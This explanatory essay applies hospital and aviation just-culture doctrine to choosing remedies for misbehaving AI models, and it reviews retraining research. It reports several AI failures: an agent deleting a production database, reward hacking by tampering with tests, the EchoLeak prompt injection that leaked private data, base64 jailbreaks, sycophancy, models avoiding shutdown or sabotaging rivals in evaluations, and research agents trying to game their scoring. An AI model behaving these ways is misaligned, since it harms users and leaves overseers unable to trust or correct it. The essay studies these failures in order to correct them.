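# Just-culture responses and their counterparts for AI models: retraining, restriction and retirement

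## How just culture matches the response to the behavior

Just culture is a safety doctrine under which an organization bases its response to a failure on the kind of behavior that caused it, regardless of the damage done. It developed in aviation and spread to health care. A hospital that follows it consoles a nurse who made an honest slip, coaches one who took a shortcut without seeing the danger, and disciplines one who knowingly put a patient at serious risk. When an AI model misbehaves, the company that built it must similarly decide whether to retrain the model, restrict what it may do or retire it, depending on the failure.

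The idea goes back to James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government group, gives his 1997 definition of just culture as an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to share safety information, and even rewarded for it, but also know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. In *Human error* (2000), Reason treated a shared understanding of that line as the precondition for getting people to report at all.

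Reason criticized both the old habit of punishing whoever touched the controls last and the "no-blame" movement of the 1990s. He thought the movement was a step forward but incomplete, because it had no way to deal with people who wilfully and repeatedly do dangerous things. In his foreword to the *Roadmap*, he estimated that only about 10 per cent of the actions that contribute to bad events are culpable. He offered the figure as a general indication from aviation organizations and cited no study for it.

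### From four categories to three

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, wrote the text that brought the doctrine into hospitals, *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001). It sorts blameworthy conduct into four categories: human error, negligence (failing to recognize a risk one should have recognized), recklessness (consciously disregarding a known risk) and the knowing violation of a rule.

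The labels overlap, which causes trouble in two of Marx's own cases. In one, a phlebotomist, whose job is to draw blood, labels her tubes at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside because the bright lights annoy her patient. She picks up a stray tube of someone else's blood and labels it as her patient's, and the patient later has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. In the other, a technologist who dislikes her supervisor skips a required second check, forges a colleague's initials and issues the blood. It happens to be the right unit, and nobody is harmed. Both women knowingly broke a rule, but most people find the forger far more culpable. Marx attributes this to the risk she knew she was taking.

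So rule-breaking is a poor guide to blame. Marx cites a US airline that found knowing violations of company policy in over half of its maintenance mishaps. He attributes most of these violations to habits that had developed without the workforce noticing the danger. In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on a US government patient-safety site, he divides behavior into human error, at-risk behavior and reckless behavior, and no longer treats knowing violation as a separate class. Under these classes, the phlebotomist's shortcut counts as at-risk and the forgery as reckless.

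Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) quotes Marx's later wording of the definitions, from a 2019 article. In that article he also added two classes for people who cause harm knowingly or on purpose, but the original three remain the ones in common use. The table takes its definition of honest error from the 2001 primer and the other two from the 2019 wording. Its last column follows ECRI's guide for hospitals, *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*.

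| Behavior | Marx's wording | Response to the person | What management changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest error | Conduct that "inadvertently causes or could cause an undesirable outcome" | Console | Design: barriers, fail-safes and simpler procedures, so that one slip cannot do harm |
| At-risk behavior | A choice whose risk "is not recognized or is mistakenly believed to be justified" | Coach | Incentives: remove the obstacles to the safe choice and the rewards for the shortcut |
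| Recklessness | "conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | Sanction | Discipline, from reprimand to dismissal, sometimes with design changes as well, such as tighter controls against drug theft |

Coaching is the least obvious of the three responses. ECRI describes it as a conversation about a risk the person missed or wrongly dismissed, and why they took it. Repeating the rule is not coaching, since the person usually knows the rule already. Coaching is also not enough on its own. If a ward admires a nurse for getting through six admissions in a shift, and she does it by cutting corners, the daily praise encourages the risk-taking that coaching is meant to reduce.

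Suppose a nurse gives a patient 100 mg of a drug instead of the 10 mg ordered, and the patient suffers the same injury in each of three scenarios. In the first, a colleague interrupts her while she is programming the infusion pump, and she keys an extra zero. This is an honest error, so her manager consoles her, and the hospital sets the pump to refuse a dose that large. In the second, the pump already has such a limit in its drug library, but everyone on the ward bypasses the library because looking up a drug takes too long. She bypasses it too, keys the extra zero, and no alarm sounds. The bypass is at-risk behavior, so her manager coaches her and the rest of the ward, and the hospital makes the lookup faster. In the third, she comes to work drunk, knowing that she is unfit to handle drugs, and keys the extra zero. The hospital disciplines her.

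The slip at the keypad and the injury are the same each time, but the choice that came before the slip differs, and just culture bases the response on that choice.

Some schemes give more weight to the outcome than to the behavior. Marx describes a Texas hospital that scored nurses' medication errors, assigning 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse who scored more than 55 points could be dismissed. Marx estimated that an intoxicated nurse whose patient was unharmed could score between 10 and 20, while a careful nurse whose patient died would score in the 80s or 90s.

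### The substitution test and the legal definition

To tell the versions apart, an investigator needs some view of what was in the nurse's mind, which nobody can observe. Reason's *substitution test* assesses this indirectly. The investigator imagines a colleague with the same training, motivation and experience in the same circumstances, and asks whether that colleague might have made the same error. The Global Aviation Information Network suggests asking real colleagues whether they would have acted any differently, given how events looked at the time. If they answer "probably not", blame has no useful role.

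In Reason's decision tree, the substitution test comes after three other questions: whether the person intended the act and its consequences, then whether drugs or alcohol played a part, then whether the person knowingly broke a workable procedure. Poor training or selection may still excuse a person who fails the test, and someone who passes but has a history of unsafe acts may need corrective training, without blame.

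University of Utah Health describes a case in which a newer care assistant closed the door of a patient with heart failure because the ward was noisy and the patient valued his privacy. The patient fell, lay unseen for nearly 15 minutes with a broken hip, and died. Staff on the unit understood that doors should stay open, but no policy required it and nobody had told the assistant. Despite the death, the hospital classed the event as a system error and consoled the assistant.

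One weakness of the test is that it measures what is normal, and normal practice can be dangerous. Marx put doctors' compliance with hand-hygiene standards on ward rounds at close to 50 per cent, so a doctor who doesn't clean their hands passes easily. This is tolerable within just culture because a pass moves the remedy from the individual to the group and its working conditions.

The European Union (2014) wrote just culture into its regulation on reporting aviation occurrences. The definition, reprinted in full in the Bulgarian Civil Aviation Administration's *Just Culture and Safety Management*, protects front-line staff from punishment for acts, omissions and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". This protection does not cover gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts. *European Union Regulations*, on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, quotes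 the article that lists the exceptions, including "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk". This is close to Marx's recklessness, though it is easier to prove that a risk was obvious than that the person saw it.

### Why the doctrine limits punishment

Marx argues for restraint because punishment deters people who choose to take a risk but does little to prevent unintended errors. He also argues that punishment deprives the organization of information. If the phlebotomist had expected discipline, she could have claimed that she followed procedure, and the hospital would not have learned how the tube came to carry the wrong name.

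Marx quotes the opposing argument from the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal law: people who know that carelessness may bring punishment have an extra motive to take care. That is plausible, but we need figures to settle whether the added care outweighs the lost reports.

Marx cites testimony to the US Congress by Lucian Leape of Harvard that hospital reporting systems capture only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors. Leape blamed a punitive climate, but the percentage alone cannot show why staff did not report the other errors.

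A change in Danish law comes closer to a test. Before 2001, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, controllers were failing to report cases in which aircraft came too close together because they feared sanctions. A law that took effect in August 2001 gave immunity to anyone who reported an occurrence within 72 hours, unless it involved an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. Disclosing who had reported also became an offense.

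In the first year, the Danish air traffic control provider received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before. That comparison overstates the law's effect, since the new system took in many minor events. For losses of separation alone, the *Roadmap* gives 40 to 50 reports, up from 15, roughly a threefold rise. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 per cent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a Danish government paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The effect also lasted. Christensen (2007), for the Danish aviation authority, counted 20,722 occurrences by March 2007, about 3,700 a year.

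But the same law also made reporting compulsory, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from immunity and how much from the duty to report. The duty probably doesn't explain all of it, because it is hard to enforce when only the person who erred knows of the error.

A controller who had immunity could still face action from the employer. SKYbrary lists retraining, limits on the positions a controller may work and withdrawal of certification as steps an employer sometimes has to take. These closely resemble the three remedies for AI models. The employer takes them to make the work safe, never to punish the controller.

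### Who draws the line

 

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, disputes that there is a fixed line between acceptable and culpable behavior. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, he shows that a standard definition of negligence raises further questions about what the normal standard is, how far below it is too far, and what a prudent person would have done. Each answer is a judgment, and people who know the outcome overestimate what anyone could have foreseen. He concludes that "there only are people who draw it." The important question is who has the power to call an act reckless, because a risk manager who fears a lawsuit has her own reasons for choosing that label or avoiding it.

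Marx offers some evidence for this himself. Hospital staff judged the same lapse in hand hygiene very differently depending on whether the offender was a doctor or a nurse. He also concedes that nobody can make a behavior reckless just by declaring it so. If a hospital declares it reckless to skip the pause before surgery but then ignores surgeons who skip it, the omission drifts back to being at-risk behavior.

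The reply is that an organization still has to draw a line somewhere. The *Roadmap* argues that a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with staff, and such an amnesty would also leave the public unprotected against deliberate harm. Dekker makes much of this case himself and accepts that people often make such judgments, so his objection works better as a demand about procedure than as a case against categories. European law partly meets that demand. The Finnish transport agency Traficom explains that organizations must consult staff representatives before adopting their just-culture rules, but prosecutors and judges still decide what counts as gross negligence.

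Dekker's alternative, restorative just culture, starts from who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. He thinks an organization can combine it with the older kind of just culture.

### Terms for AI models

A language model is a program that continues text, and its behavior depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, to make similar answers more likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every task, a change aimed at one behavior can alter others.

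In *reinforcement learning*, the developer supplies a score instead of example answers. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The score is the weak point because a model can sometimes earn it without doing the task. If a programming task awards points for passing tests, for example, code that tampers with the tests can earn full marks without solving the problem. This is called *reward hacking*, and training reinforces it as readily as an honest solution.

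A *prompt* is the text a model receives when someone uses it, including any standing instructions. It can change the model's behavior a great deal without changing the weights. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Investigators read these steps for clues to why a model acted as it did, but they are not a reliable record of the computation behind the answer.

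A *held-out test* is a test whose content and score play no part in training. Suppose a developer finds 50 prompts that set off some misbehavior and trains the model on all 50. If the model then behaves well on those prompts, that shows the training worked on them. The developer needs a held-out test to find out whether the model still misbehaves on other prompts.

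## What each response does, and what could do the same for an AI model

Consoling, coaching and sanctioning each serve several purposes, some of which only make sense for people. For example, a manager consoles a nurse partly so that she will report her next error too. An AI developer doesn't need to win a model's trust in this way, because it can read the logs. To find counterparts for a model, it helps to consider each response's purposes separately.

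### The jobs inside each response

Consoling keeps a good worker willing to report, and it turns the manager's attention from the worker to the system. Marx describes a technologist who is on her way to fetch a patient's own stored blood when a colleague stops her with a question. At the refrigerator, she takes two units of donated blood instead. A computer warning exposes the mistake before the blood reaches the patient. Discipline would do little here, since she never chose to take the wrong units. But the hospital can address the interruption, for example by making staff reconfirm the order whenever they are interrupted, as many pilots do with their checklists.

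The attention to the system applies fully to a model. Here the system is everything outside the weights that affects the model's behavior, such as its instructions, its tools and the rule used to score it.

Willingness to report matters much less for an AI model, because the developer has other ways to find out what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep complete activity logs for *agents*, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. A log holds the prompts, the material the agent retrieved, the reasoning it wrote out and the actions it took.

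Logs have gaps, however. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues also cite a finding that penalizing a model for reasoning about reward hacking can hide the misbehavior without ending it. This is roughly similar to an employee who stops reporting for fear of discipline.

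People who work with the model still need protection when they report its failures. Marx observed that in a new reporting system employees first report faulty equipment, which carries no risk of retaliation, then other people's errors, then their own errors and finally their own violations of policy. A model's failure often results from a scoring rule that an engineer wrote or a test that an engineer set up. For that engineer, reporting the failure means admitting an error, which is harder than reporting faulty equipment, even though a failed model looks like faulty equipment.

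Coaching corrects a misjudged risk, uncovers the reasons for the risky choice and removes the reward for it. ECRI distinguishes coaching from counseling, which is often the first step in discipline. It wants managers to coach whenever they see a dangerous shortcut, without waiting for an accident.

A conversation with a model changes the text in its prompt but not its weights, so a correction made there ends with the conversation unless the developer adds it to the standing instructions or trains the model on it. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, discusses a user whose coding agent, made by Replit, deleted a production database, the live data behind a working service. The user asked the agent to write a groveling letter of apology, but the letter did not change the model's weights. Goedecke calls forcing such admissions "a really bad idea".

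In reinforcement learning, the score is the incentive, so a developer can remove the reward by fixing the scoring rule. A nurse can slow down the day after her ward stops praising speed, but fixing the rule doesn't change the weights of a model that has already trained under it. The developer also has to train the model again or go back to an earlier version.

Sanction serves more purposes than any other response. Marx defines discipline as "harm dispensed by an authority to deter future undesirable conduct", whether by the offender or by other employees. Dismissal or suspension also removes a dangerous person from the work. Sanction also shows colleagues that the rules still apply. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, Dekker sets out the argument for this purpose, which is that staff have no reason to act carefully or to report if any conduct is tolerated.

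Whether the prospect of a penalty can deter a model is an open question. Removing a model from work where it could do harm is at least as effective as removing a person, since a developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw every copy at once. Other models, the counterparts of a person's colleagues, learn nothing from a withdrawal unless somebody trains them on accounts of it, so without that training only people can learn from it.

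That audience seems ready to blame machines. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave an AI system and a human nearly the same average blame, 64.6 and 62.1, and the difference was not statistically significant. These averages combine three conditions, and the division of blame shifted strongly between them. Still, some people would probably accept punishing a model as justice.

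Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex quoted in Fortune (2026), argued that phrases such as "going rogue" make the challenge of control "much harder than it already is". According to the article, human responsibility fades if the public believes agents act autonomously. A company could benefit from that belief by making a show of retiring a model without changing its own procedures. For a withdrawal to show that rules hold, its consequences must fall on people or companies, because they can respond to them.

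| Response | Job it does for a person | What survives for a model | What could do the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Console | Keeps a good worker willing to report | Little for the model itself; all of it for the staff and users who find failures | Complete logs, and protection for human reporters |
| Console | Turns attention to the system | All of it | Repair of the surroundings |
| Coach | Corrects a misjudged risk | Only a correction that outlasts the conversation | Standing instructions or retraining |
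| Coach | Removes the incentive | All of it, where a training score rewarded the behavior | A repaired scoring rule, followed by retraining if the model has already trained on the old one |
| Sanction | Deters the offender and others | Open for models; intact for people and companies | No established counterpart for a model |
| Sanction | Removes the offender from danger | All of it | Restriction or retirement |
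| Sanction | Shows colleagues that rules hold | Only the effect on people who are watching | Consequences for the people or company responsible |

### Just culture for the people around the model

Writers who have applied just culture to AI have mostly focused on the people who work with it. In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, imagine a controller who receives a peculiar suggestion from a digital assistant that runs on a neural network and whose reasoning nobody can follow. They ask who is to blame if something then goes wrong.

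Baumgartner and Malakis see a problem with the European definition of just culture, which protects conduct commensurate with a person's experience and training. In 2023, air traffic controllers received no formal training in AI. A controller who trusts a bad suggestion, or overrides a good one, can therefore say that the decision matched their training, and responsibility shifts to the organization that installed the assistant. Baumgartner and Malakis conclude that the organization is responsible for the "black box", and they extend the duty of care to engineers, testers and safety staff.

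The argument about training is convincing because it relies only on the existing definition. Their further claim, that just culture itself may need redefining, is less developed, and they admit they have no definitive answers. They say that just culture exists to allow for fallible human judgment, which AI by design does not take into account. They don't say how the assistant itself should be treated.

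*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) is about the organizations that build and run AI systems. It adopts the lessons of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, that operator error is a product of the environment and that "blame is the enemy of safety". One of its cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and most press coverage focused on her. US accident investigators named her role as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against the complacency that automation causes.

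Dobbe recommends just culture as the remedy and takes the procedure from Dekker. An organization should keep its handling of adverse events separate from performance reviews and allow appeals. It should also involve people who know the work and decide openly who chooses them. Dobbe offers no evidence from AI companies that this works. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also endorses investigation without blame, but warns that nobody can install a safety culture like software. Whether such practices change anything depends on who has authority and what the organization rewards.

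Procedure matters for AI models too, because Dekker's question of who gets to classify a failure applies to them. The same company often trains a model, writes its instructions, runs the test and investigates the result. Its investigators may be tempted to blame the model, which protects the team that set up the test from criticism, or to blame the test, which lets the company avoid saying that its product has a dangerous tendency. Outside investigators would reduce both temptations, provided they could see the logs.

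### Two ways to pair the remedies

No established scheme pairs the three responses with remedies for a model, so any pairing is an analogy that needs to be justified. The most natural one matches consoling with repairing the model's surroundings, coaching with retraining, and sanction with restriction or retirement. It follows the table fairly closely, but it fails as a rule for choosing a remedy.

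Suppose one agent misreads a date and books the wrong flight. Another skips a slow safety check because its training rewarded speed. A third deletes a customer's files after writing in its reasoning that the deletion will cause serious damage and that nobody has approved it. These resemble honest error, at-risk behavior and recklessness, as far as those terms fit a model. The developer may well retrain the model in all three cases. Training can reduce even simple slips, because how often a model makes them depends on its weights, whereas a nurse who already knows how to key in a dose gains little from another lesson.

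The pairing doesn't hold even for people. Marx lists retraining and a move to a more suitable job among the "non-punitive tools" for workers who make repeated errors. He treats lack of qualification similarly, since it may only mean the organization put someone to work without training them properly.

Restriction also often implies no fault. A developer may keep a new model off the internet because nobody has tested it there. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* compares agents to dogs, whose owners should either train them to behave around people or keep them where they cannot bite, and are at fault for a bite in either case. The comparison has limits, but it does show that an owner can restrict a dog without punishing it.

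In the other pairing, retraining, restriction and retirement are increasingly harsh responses to increasingly serious failures, much like the progressive discipline used in many workplaces. The points scheme at the Texas hospital started with coaching, followed by a written warning, a compulsory remedial review and then possible dismissal. A nurse whose single slip killed a patient could go straight to the last stage.

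A ladder of responses for AI models would have the same fault if developers chose the step according to the damage done. The order of the steps, from retraining to restriction to retirement, is also doubtful. Removing an agent's permission to delete files can take minutes, and the developer can reverse it. Retraining is supposedly the mildest step, but it is harder to contain and can have the most unpredictable side effects. Ezell and colleagues describe how OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI explained that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

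Escalation also means something different for a model. If an employee repeats an offense after a warning, the manager may infer that the warning was too weak, whereas a developer whose model repeats a failure after retraining learns first that the retraining did not work. The failure of the retraining, rather than the repetition itself, may then justify restricting or retiring the model.

Remedies are better chosen by what they do than by degree of fault, which is the basis of both pairings. Repair deals with a cause outside the model, retraining tries to change a tendency in its weights, and restriction or retirement limits the harm while that tendency remains or while nobody knows whether it exists. One incident may need several of these remedies, and their order may depend on how quickly each can be done. For example, a developer might restrict the model the same day, investigate, repair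 whatever is broken, and then decide whether to retrain it.

### Repairing the surroundings

Repair is the closest match to the practical side of consoling. Marx asks readers to imagine carmakers putting the accelerator, brake and clutch in any order they liked. Accidents would rise sharply, and disciplining drivers would not bring them down. Some failures of AI models are similar, and the fault can lie in several places.

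One thing the developer can fix is the scoring rule. If a model can tamper with the tests that score its code, the developer should move the tests out of its reach and run them on a clean copy. Ezell and colleagues note that a developer can fix a misspecified reward by redesigning it or by stating the goal of the task more clearly.

Ambiguous instructions can also cause errors. "Produce a concise summary" leaves more room for interpretation than "produce a three-sentence summary". Instructions can also be clear but wrong. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said a change to the chatbot's standing instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The fault lay with the instruction and whatever process let someone insert it. Retraining Grok to ignore such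 instructions would have damaged its ability to follow standing instructions, which developers rely on.

A test can also be at fault. If engineers tell a model that it is working in a sealed simulation, but the test environment connects to the real internet, the model may attack a real system while carrying out the exercise as described. Engineers can fix this by closing the connection and checking before each run that it is still closed. Misconfigured tests played a part in the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems.

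Tools also contribute to errors in more ordinary work. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes an agent that ran a series of commands to put files in a new directory and proceeded as if all of them had succeeded, though some had failed. This is about as close as a model comes to an honest error. The developer can make the tool return a clear failure message, require a check that the files have arrived before the next step, and keep a backup that the agent cannot alter.

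That last measure is also a restriction, so the two remedies overlap. Ezell and colleagues count excessive tool access, meaning more tools or privileges than the task requires, as a defect in the agent's context. Removing the excess repairs that defect. A restriction in the fuller sense removes privileges the task does need, which makes the agent less useful.

### An example: the EchoLeak vulnerability

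Deciding whether the surroundings were at fault takes a method. Ezell and colleagues adapt theirs from accident investigation, where analysts trace an unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the organization. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- *System factors* come from development: the training data and feedback, the learning method, the standing instructions, and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that passes text and commands between the model, the user and the tools.
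- *Contextual factors* come from the particular use: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.
- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term covers observable flaws in behavior and implies no human-like state of mind.

The scheme has been applied to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot's language model reveal private information without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

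Among the system factors, the scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious text coming in and to stop confidential data going out. The main contextual factor was the attacker's email, which was in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway.

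That last uncertainty would matter most to a just-culture investigator, because the first possibility resembles a mistake and the second could resemble something worse. Public information isn't enough to resolve it. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the agent's outputs and reasoning, and the records of Microsoft's defenses before and after the fix. Even then, investigators might remain unsure, because an agent's written reasoning is not a reliable record.

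Better filters make sense under either reading, so Microsoft could begin repairs before anyone resolved the question. The three groups do not determine whether to repair or retrain, because training data and scaffolding are both system factors but only training data shapes the weights. An investigator must also ask whether the cause would remain if the model moved to a different product.

### When repair is not enough

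Repair is not enough when the same *disposition*, a tendency that the weights carry from one setting to another, would cause harm elsewhere. A filter on incoming email protects Copilot's inbox, but if the underlying model tends to follow instructions wherever it finds them, an attacker can hide the same text in a web page or a tool description. One remedy is to train the model to rank instructions by source, so that it gives commands from the developer or user priority over those in retrieved documents.

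Ezell and colleagues give another example, in which some models that refuse a harmful request in plain English have complied when the user encoded it in base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A developer could add a filter that decodes base64. But models have also failed in other languages at tasks they manage in English, which suggests a wider weakness in handling requests that look different but mean the same thing. A developer who relied on a separate filter for each disguise would always have to add another when a new disguise got through.

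Dobbe's account of system safety gives a good reason to doubt that every failure calls for retraining, even though the weights contribute to everything a model does. He argues that developers should expect models to fail and should examine whether the safeguards around them hold when that happens. On this view, retraining a model but leaving a defective safeguard in place only makes further accidents less frequent.

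However, the case for changing a model's weights gets stronger the more widely the model runs. A hospital can fix unsafe conditions on its own wards, but a developer may sell one model to thousands of businesses whose instructions, tools and data it never sees, so it cannot fix all the settings where the model runs. A disposition that is harmless in the developer's own products may also do damage in someone else's.

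Developers can gather evidence on which situation they face by reconstructing the incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the exact model version, settings, scaffolding code and random seeds, which fix the element of chance in a model's output. With these, investigators can replay the episode, correct the suspected fault and see whether the misbehavior stops. They should then test the model in other contexts that lack that fault. If it misbehaves there too, the developer has to change the weights or keep the model out of those contexts.

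## How retraining works, and where it has corrected misbehavior

Retraining is meant to remove a bad disposition by training the model further on examples of it. Developers collect these examples, specify what the model should do instead, update the weights and test the result. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent built at Anthropic that carries out all four steps with little human help. Automating these steps required spelling out choices that a human team might make intuitively.

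### From one bad answer to a retrained model

One failure they worked on is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. For example, a model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but when the user objects that it must be Sydney, the model apologizes and agrees. A3 can start from a single example like this.

A3 first finds out how far the problem extends. It writes a hypothesis about what triggered the bad answer, varies one or two details at a time, and generates 20 queries per version that should trigger the same failure. It uses the model's failure rate on these queries to choose the next variation. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses produce about 1,100 queries. A3 also writes harmless counterparts, such as conversations in which the user is right to object, because a model trained only on the bad cases could learn never to admit a mistake.

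The next step is to train the model toward the better behavior. A3 mainly uses *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on good answers. *Preference training* uses a good and a bad answer to each query, and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. A developer who uses reinforcement learning can instead subtract points whenever a grader detects the misbehavior.

The weight update that follows can damage unrelated skills. Zhang and colleagues reused settings that had worked on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on the similar-sized Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's score on a broad academic test fell from 46 to 12 per cent. To limit such damage, A3 mixes ordinary training data with the corrective examples and trains a small add-on instead of changing the original weights.

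A3 keeps about a tenth of the hypotheses out of training for the final test, for example those least like the rest. It also counts how often the model has become too defensive on the harmless counterparts.

### What the training objective leaves open

Supervised fine-tuning looks for weights that make the following average as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where ℓ(θ; x, y) = −log p(y | x; θ)

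Here n is the number of cases, xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the answer the developer wants, and θ stands for the model's weights. p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The loss ℓ is zero if the model is certain to give the wanted answer, about 0.7 if the probability is one half, and about 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. Preference training and reinforcement learning replace ℓ with other measures, but they still average over cases or tasks that the developer supplied.

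The developer cares about a different average, taken over all the prompts that users will send. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, and in each of them the user objects politely. Model A keeps its correct answer whoever objects. Model B keeps it when the objection is polite but drops it when the user claims to be a professor. If both models give the same probabilities to the 1,000 wanted answers, L is the same for both. None of the training cases includes a user who claims to be a professor, so L can't favor A over B, however long training continues.

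Model A is an example of *correction* because the misbehavior is gone both in situations the training covered and in those it did not. Model B is an example of *concealment* if the developer's tests also contain only polite users, because the misbehavior disappears from the tests but persists elsewhere. "Concealment" here does not imply intent by the model.

Training on a wider range of users helps to separate the two. If the developer adds 200 cases with professors, B's loss rises and training pushes the weights away from B. But nobody can list every kind of user, so the model's behavior with the others depends on *generalization*, which is how far a change learned on some inputs carries over to others.

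Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well beyond the training examples, sometimes for the worse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning on harmless prompts that makes a model less likely to refuse requests, including harmful ones that never appeared in the training data. A developer who retrains a model to correct misbehavior hopes the correction will generalize in the same way.

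### How this differs from coaching a person

A manager who coaches the phlebotomist from Marx's case can explain how labeling tubes away from the bedside led to the mix-up. The phlebotomist can then apply that reason to specimens the manager didn't mention, such as urine samples. She can also explain it back in her own words, so the manager can catch a misunderstanding before the next shift. People sometimes agree without understanding, so a sensible manager also watches what she does afterwards.

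The formula above includes a reason only if the developer writes it into the examples. A model can repeat the reason when asked, but that doesn't show how it will behave on the next prompt. So the developer has to rely on tests much more than the manager does.

Training a model on examples of good conduct can also have surprisingly little effect. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training Claude only on responses in which it resisted the temptation to sabotage a competing AI or avoid shutdown. The training situations closely matched those in the evaluation, yet the rate of misaligned behavior fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

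### How far A3's fixes carried over

A3 did better on sycophancy. On hypotheses kept out of training, the retrained Qwen model was sycophantic in 5.3 per cent of cases and wrongly defensive in 1.1 per cent. On a published benchmark that A3 had not written, the sycophancy rate fell from 68.0 to 42.0 per cent. Scores on a published test of political neutrality rose from 45.7 to 70.4 per cent, and scores on the academic test barely changed.

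These are real reductions on outside tests, but a lot of sycophancy remains. The two sycophancy tests measure different things, so the scores of 5.3 and 42.0 can't be compared directly. But a developer who had run only A3's own test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on an older sycophancy dataset, which made it more sycophantic on A3's tests and worse on the published test. They conclude that A3's data is more comprehensive. That is plausible, but they used training settings that A3 had chosen for its own data, which may have disadvantaged the older dataset.

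The improvement in sycophancy was much smaller on Llama, at little more than 2 percentage points. To protect Llama's other skills, A3 had used ordinary examples for 85 per cent of the training data, which left little data for correcting sycophancy.

### Ten failures under several kinds of test

The broadest evidence of correction comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They first released the work in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then narrowed the claim in the title.

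For each of ten failures, the researchers chose an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights with plenty of room to improve. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then designed the retraining. The agents typically tried about 150 methods per failure, each limited to around 30 minutes of training on one chip. They could not see the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

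The agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues measure success on each benchmark as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of three gaps scores 43 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 63. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

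The table shows the best method for six of the ten failures. Its last column describes the held-out benchmark.

| Failure | Model | Gap closed | Held-out benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Text adventures in which earning points conflicts with acting ethically |
| Deception under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying commands hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
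| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | Phi-4-mini | 67% | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Hallucination (claims the source does not support) | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | False assumptions and repeated pushback |

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark, which is evidence of at least partial correction. But Chen and colleagues chose held-out tests that probe the same mechanism in a new setting. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, for example, so a fix for one is weak evidence of a fix for the other.

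The percentages are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many noisy scores. A monitor caught the agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and none of these attempts became a reported result. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the mistakes that survive optimization tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such checks.

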